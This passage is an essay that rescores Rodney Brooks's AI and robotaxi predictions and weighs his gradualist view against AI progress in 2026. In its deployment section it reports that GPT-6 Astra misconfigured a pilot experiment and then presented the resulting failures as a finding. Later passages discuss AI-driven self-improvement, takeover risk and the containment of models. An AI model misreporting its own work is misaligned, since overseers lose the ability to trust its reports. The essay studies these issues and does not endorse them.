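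How often the cars need help is not public. In January 2025, Brooks cited reports that they needed it once every one or two miles, and a year later he wrote "every few miles". Readers disputed the first figure on the technology forum Hacker News, in the discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One argued that passengers would notice if their car kept stopping to wait for advice. Another said they had heard from friends that the cars needed help less than once every 100 miles.

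Several of those readers accused Brooks of moving the goalposts. The charge is only partly fair, because he raised the objection long before Waymo's success in San Francisco. In a comment from January 2019, he defined driverless as having no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In January 2021, he listed questions that reporters should ask about any such service, including whether a remote person could set a waypoint to free a stuck car. He tightened the standard between those dates, since a service whose helpers only give advice could pass the first version but not the second. The prediction itself includes neither version, only the word "driverless".

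The prediction's wording supports his other complaint better. Waymo decides where to pick passengers up, and it has sometimes dropped Brooks half a block from home in the rain, so passengers are not entirely free to choose the location. Still, half a block is a small shortfall compared with eight years, so "too pessimistic" would have been the fairer verdict.

In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his rule for the prediction about 50 cities and agreed to count services with remote helpers, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, which Brooks expected it to do. Even under the looser rule, it would then have to add 40 more in 2027 to prove him wrong. The same change would probably have proved his 2032 prediction wrong. He may already regard that prediction as settled, because his table lists seven car dates from 2031 to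 2045 and he counts only six as open.

The helpers matter to Brooks because the economic case for robotaxis was that nobody would have to pay a driver. One Hacker News reader answered that factories benefited from automation without eliminating the machine operator, because one operator could run eight machines. By that standard, what matters is how many cars each helper can look after, and in 2021 Waymo would not tell reporters whether it was more than one.

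### The next big thing

Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and that there were already papers about it. He now says it was LLMs, which took off in 2023 and are based on the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Brooks admits he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date.

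The phrase "beyond deep learning" is the problem because LLMs are deep neural networks, as one Hacker News reader pointed out. Brooks himself described them in January 2026 as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. He was also stricter before LLMs succeeded. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates but dismissed them because they all came out of the deep learning tradition.

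A year later, just after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks thought researchers were converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols. He suggested that ChatGPT might be an example. By January 2024 he had settled on LLMs.

Brooks deserves credit for expecting a major change in the field within that window, and from work already published. But by the standard he applied in 2022, LLMs do not qualify, and the BY 2027 date should still be open. He was more generous to himself here than in the other two disputed verdicts.

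### An agent that remembers

The third case is a conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He thought deployment would follow quickly because millions of people already had smart speakers at home.

In January 2024 Brooks judged that half of this prediction had come true. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he said he had been too optimistic. He thought an LLM would need a separate memory for past events, and probably continuous updates to the model itself.

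By then assistants had a simple version of the first. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations without changing its underlying network. That looks like long-term context as the 2018 prediction worded it, so a lenient judge could mark the prediction correct. Brooks instead asks for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which is much harder and which the prediction did not mention.

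A stricter standard lost him a point here, although it had saved him one with the taxis. Both times, it led him to conclude that the technology had not really arrived. Nearly all the misses he records are cases where a technology took longer than he predicted. When he writes that he was "too optimistic", he is admitting an error that supports his general view that everything takes longer than people think.

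### How easy is it to be right?

One Hacker News reader joked that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could replace the scorecards. A forecaster who predicted that nothing on the list would happen by the date given would get 8 of the 13 settled AI dates right, compared with 11 for Brooks.

Without the prediction that was already true in 2018 and the disputed 2027 date for the next big thing, Brooks leads by only 9 to 8. If a stricter judge also rejected his verdict on the popular press, he would lose 9 to 8. The sample is small, but it offers little evidence that he can tell which AI advances will come on time.

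Nor did he give probabilities. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance to an event that never happened scores 0.81, while someone who said 60 percent scores 0.36. This penalizes overconfidence and rewards justified certainty. Brooks's labels can do neither, because readers cannot tell whether NET 2032 meant that he was almost sure or merely thought it likely.

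Brooks also scores his own predictions, and some critics wanted him to use an outside forecasting platform such as Metaculus. His records contain at least one unexplained discrepancy. He says he has never altered the dates, but the 2021 scorecard predicts the first limited driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while later scorecards say no earlier than 2021. The discrepancy doesn't change his verdict, because he holds that no such service existed before 2022.

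The best defense of the NET dates is that in 2018 they contradicted what powerful people were telling the public. Brooks kept a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly by industry executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks reports that none had come true, presumably by the same strict definition of self-driving that he applies to Waymo. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. The rock's forecast would also have been more accurate than the executives', but few people with Brooks's standing were making it publicly.

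Brooks has also been strict about excuses. In January 2021 he refused to let other forecasters blame the pandemic for their missed dates, because he had accused them of underestimating the unexpected. He counted his own forecast for space tourism as a miss when Blue Origin's change of plan made it wrong.

But the scorecard leaves out many of his looser forecasts. In January 2023 Brooks wrote that LLMs might find a niche but that their novelty would wear off, a forecast that has held up poorly. He also wrote that existing cryptocurrencies would lose their remaining value. Three years later he congratulated himself for deciding in 2018 not to predict the price of Bitcoin, a subject he had no expertise in, but did not mention his 2023 forecast about cryptocurrencies.

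A favorable 2024 review in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quotes his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". By January 2026 he was calling the hype the craziest he had ever seen. He gave no dates for any of these forecasts, so they never appeared in the tables.

In that review, Hiltzik suggested that skeptics had been right about robotaxis, since the authorities had ordered some off the streets. That verdict soon looked dated, as Waymo went on to provide 4 million rides that year. Hiltzik was just as favorable in 2026. He asked Waymo about Brooks's complaint but otherwise mostly relayed Brooks's own verdicts. He didn't rescore the list row by row in either column, and the Hacker News critics concentrated on a few cases.

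### Five predictions for 2026 through 2035

With few dates left to review, Brooks promised a new set of predictions in January 2025. He posted them that March and repeated them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They cover 2026 through 2035 and have no individual dates.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Precise enough to fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful quantum computers will directly imitate physical systems, mainly for materials and physics, and will not be general-purpose machines | A general-purpose quantum computer doing valuable work in another field | Yes, though "successful" is loose |
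| Only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US; the rate of human intervention will decide profitability | Another company running a large driverless service | Yes for the companies; the intervention rate is secret |
| Robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" beside human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanism | Walking humanoids of today's design working safely among the public | Yes for safety; hardly for hands |
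| Researchers will find several promising replacements for today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner by 2036 | One new design displacing the rest, or no serious candidates | Yes, if people can agree on a winner |
| LLMs that can explain which data led to an answer will be key to good products, and companies will compete over mechanisms to keep LLMs under control | Almost nothing | No |

The claim about Waymo and Zoox is the boldest. Tesla has announced robotaxi plans for several cities, and if it built a large service with nobody in the front seats, Brooks would clearly be wrong. The claim about hands is much harder to disprove. In January 2026 Brooks added that dexterity might "improve markedly" in the next ten years and still be pathetic, but he didn't describe a hand good enough to prove him wrong.

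## Gradual change and the merger of humans with machines

The scorecard does not test the broadest claims of the 2008 essay. In it, Brooks argued that machines would improve gradually, that AGI would probably not arrive before 2030, and that people would merge with their machines before any standalone superhuman intelligence existed. He concluded that people would stay a step ahead of the machines and need not fear a takeover. That conclusion depends on the merger, but each of the other claims could be wrong on its own.

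### Why Brooks expects slow change

Brooks (2017) listed "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that whatever has been doubling will keep doubling, among seven mistakes people make about the future of AI. He argued that the doubling might not continue because engineers can reach a physical limit, customers can stop wanting more, or the process may never have been exponential.

His example of customers losing interest was the iPod chart he had shown at the 2007 summit. Its trend implied 160,000 gigabytes of storage by 2017, but the largest iPod held 128. Storage stopped doubling once a device could hold a person's whole music collection.

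Brooks thought progress in AI had never been exponential. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, and he called its success "an isolated event". He thought more such events might follow, each rapidly improving performance, but that no law governs how often they occur and no one can predict when they will. This view allows for sudden jumps, unlike the smooth, generation-by-generation improvement he described in 2008.

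Brooks also expects deployment to be slow. In 2017 factories still relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one large manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he writes that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Improvements may then arrive every six months, "and it feels like the ground is shaking under us". But even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, because many businesses wait to see how it works for others or dislike changing how they work. He thinks people make wild predictions when they confuse these time scales.

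In November 2026, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks compared neural networks with steam power. Steam engines began by pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. They later drove factories, trains and ships, and from 1884 steam turbines generated electricity. Around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. Steam cars lost to gasoline ones, and steam was no use for airplanes or rockets. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, may also "run out of steam", though he doesn't know when.

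The comparison with steam is a fair warning against relying entirely on one method. But it is poor evidence that progress will be slow in the near future, since by Brooks's own account steam transformed the world repeatedly for about 200 years.

### The pace in 2026

Two weeks later, OpenAI published new evidence on how far neural networks had got. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of their training. The measure is

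log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and *N* is the number of pieces. Lower is better. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the right text rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and has risen by 17 percent a year since.

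Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took this as confirmation that the method has not reached its limit. A year earlier, the same graph would have suggested that it had. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who decided in late 2025 that pretraining had reached its limit would have been wrong within months. The second motto in Brooks's essay, "Things don't work until they do", fits this episode better than the steam engine does.

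Whether the jump counts against gradualism depends partly on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that it was the delayed result of ordinary human work. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp bend in the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small.

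Measures of AI progress did not all speed up together. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two broad indices of AI ability stayed on trend when log-perplexity did not. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output.

The research group Epoch AI had looked for acceleration over a longer period. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. One of them was a literal singularity:

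*y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*)

Here ability *y* becomes infinite when time *t* reaches *t*₀. On the three measures that had sped up, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a single jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so this doesn't rule out runaway progress. But a jump followed by a steady climb is close to what Brooks described in 2017.

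nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, reads the record in a similar way. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with steady progress before and after in each case. The writer suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning, only later.

The alternative is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a possibility Yudkowsky raised against gradualism in 2008. In 2017 Brooks argued that self-improving AI was remote because no program could understand one page of code as well as a student a month into a first programming class. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the 1.9-fold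 acceleration, though METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, a weak version of Good's feedback loop is already running, though the acceleration so far is much smaller than an intelligence explosion would be.

### A jump in mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case for gradualism. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

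Other results came in between. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, describes how 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

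New models appeared every few months, so Brooks could answer that the machines did improve generation by generation. But they went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months, and if that counts as gradual, almost any change would. A better defense is that mathematics is unusually well suited to rapid progress, because a computer can check a proof and a model can therefore practice without a human judge. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its findings on acceleration, which came mainly from mathematics and programming, may not apply to other work.

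### How deployment can lag behind

Mathematical breakthroughs have so far changed little outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

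An employer cannot use 65 percent of a report. Somebody has to find the mistakes and fix them, which may take as long as doing the work. A simple calculation shows how much small errors matter. Suppose a job has 20 steps, nobody checks the work, and a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The model finishes the whole job correctly about a third of the time. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. A model can therefore improve for years without replacing anyone and then become useful quickly. Epoch AI has seen this happen with basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The group now partly automates that job.

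Forecasts based on benchmarks can miss this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The predicted lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI's own work and 41 times too long for Google's.

All this supports Brooks's view of deployment, with two reservations. First, his 20-year rule describes businesses that must reorganize their work, not individuals who can just open an app. More than a billion people now use AI, only four years after the release of ChatGPT. Second, slow adoption by factories would do little to slow AI research, because the companies that build the models can use each one to help develop the next without waiting for anyone else to buy it.

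### The 2030 date

Brooks predicted that AGI would probably not arrive before 2030. Three years remain, but some people already think the prediction is close to being proved wrong. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, as calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven.

By the standard of the 2008 essay, the forecast still holds. Brooks required a child's dexterity and social understanding as well as language, and the robots of 2026 cannot load a dishwasher reliably. The models' failures at Epoch AI suggest gaps even in purely mental work. But the forecast looks much less safe than it did in 2008, when Vinge's prediction of 2030 seemed the rash one. If machines surpassed people at mathematics and matched them at most office work by the end of 2029, they would satisfy many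 definitions of AGI. Brooks could then defend his forecast only by arguing that they still lacked human dexterity and consciousness.

Brooks became more cautious as the field sped up. In 2008 he thought the four childhood abilities might take as little as 10 years. By 2014 he said that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

### Merger or just phones

The idea that people will merge with robots goes back at least to Brooks's 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*. In a Salon interview about the book, *Flesh, robots and God*, he said that people would start implanting robotic technology in their bodies and so "drift in the robotic direction" while robots grew more intelligent. He cited the tens of thousands of people who already had cochlear implants, which connect directly to the nervous system and let deaf people hear. He told his children that their children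 would rebel by getting wireless internet implants and messaging friends while seeming to listen to their parents. He thought this "fairly inevitable".

A cochlear implant restores an ability that most people already have. An implant that kept people ahead of their machines would have to add knowledge or reasoning power, which is much harder. Horgan's 2008 article quotes Andrew Schwartz, whose monkeys controlled robotic arms through chips in their brains, as saying that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. Engineers would have to learn this before they could write knowledge into a brain. AI reached its billion users without such a discovery because it came as software on devices they already owned.

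Brooks described the merger in physical terms, with sensors and prosthetics added to the body and new technology built into people's heads. People now carry their phones everywhere and hand over more and more of their memory, writing and planning to assistants. This doesn't fit his description, though perhaps it already counts as a merger in a looser sense. Part of the essay supports the looser reading, since Brooks expected AI to develop in symbiosis with society, and it has. But Vinge, in the same issue, treated better computer interfaces and direct changes to the brain as separate routes to superhuman intelligence. In 2017 Brooks wrote that people walk around with their bodies "adorned with computers", which describes a phone or a watch well but falls short of the physical merger in his essay.

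The looser reading would also undermine the argument that Brooks built on the merger, which requires people to gain the machines' abilities themselves. Someone who asks a model for a proof doesn't gain the ability to find it, and may not even understand it. Aaronson, for example, hopes that mathematicians will one day understand the ideas in all 372 results, which implies that they don't yet.

AI is now advancing faster than the merger of humans and machines that Brooks expected to come first. Software in data centers finds solutions to open mathematical problems better than people do, while most people have no machine parts. This does not yet refute him, because he meant a general superhuman intelligence, and people still choose the problems and direct the work. But implants would have to improve extraordinarily fast to overtake AI.

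### Staying a step ahead

Even if machines improved gradually, people might not keep up, because human enhancement could be slower still. A company can replace a model in months, while the makers of an implant must first show that it is safe.

Brooks also has arguments against fearing AI that do not depend on humans merging with machines. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on the robotics site Robohub, he dismissed worries about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He argued that to be dangerous, a machine would need intentions of its own, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot then in use, because it decided where to clean. But it could not tell a person from a chair and had no concept of a house.

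This was a good description of 2014, but it assumes that a dangerous machine must be malevolent and must act with its own hands. A program with access to computers could do serious damage through them, and it might do so while pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly. Brooks took up that possibility in 2017 and thought it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to subvert human society yet not understand that it was causing problems for people. But a machine could understand that people object and still not care, just as a fraudster knows that the victims would object.

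His better argument is that people will get plenty of warning. He wrote that before any machine wants to destroy humanity, there will be merely belligerent machines, and before those, grumpy and annoying ones. He expected people to change both the machines and the world along the way. In 2002 he had said more simply that people would decide which robots they disliked and "put controls in them".

Gradual adjustment works only if the warnings leave enough time and the controls are effective. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and the leading laboratories have reported difficulty containing their strongest models. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Kaplan (2026) responded for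 Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's pretraining curve. He wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Brooks was right that people would try to adjust as the machines improved, but he expected the controls to come as a matter of course, and the people now responsible for building them are asking for more time.
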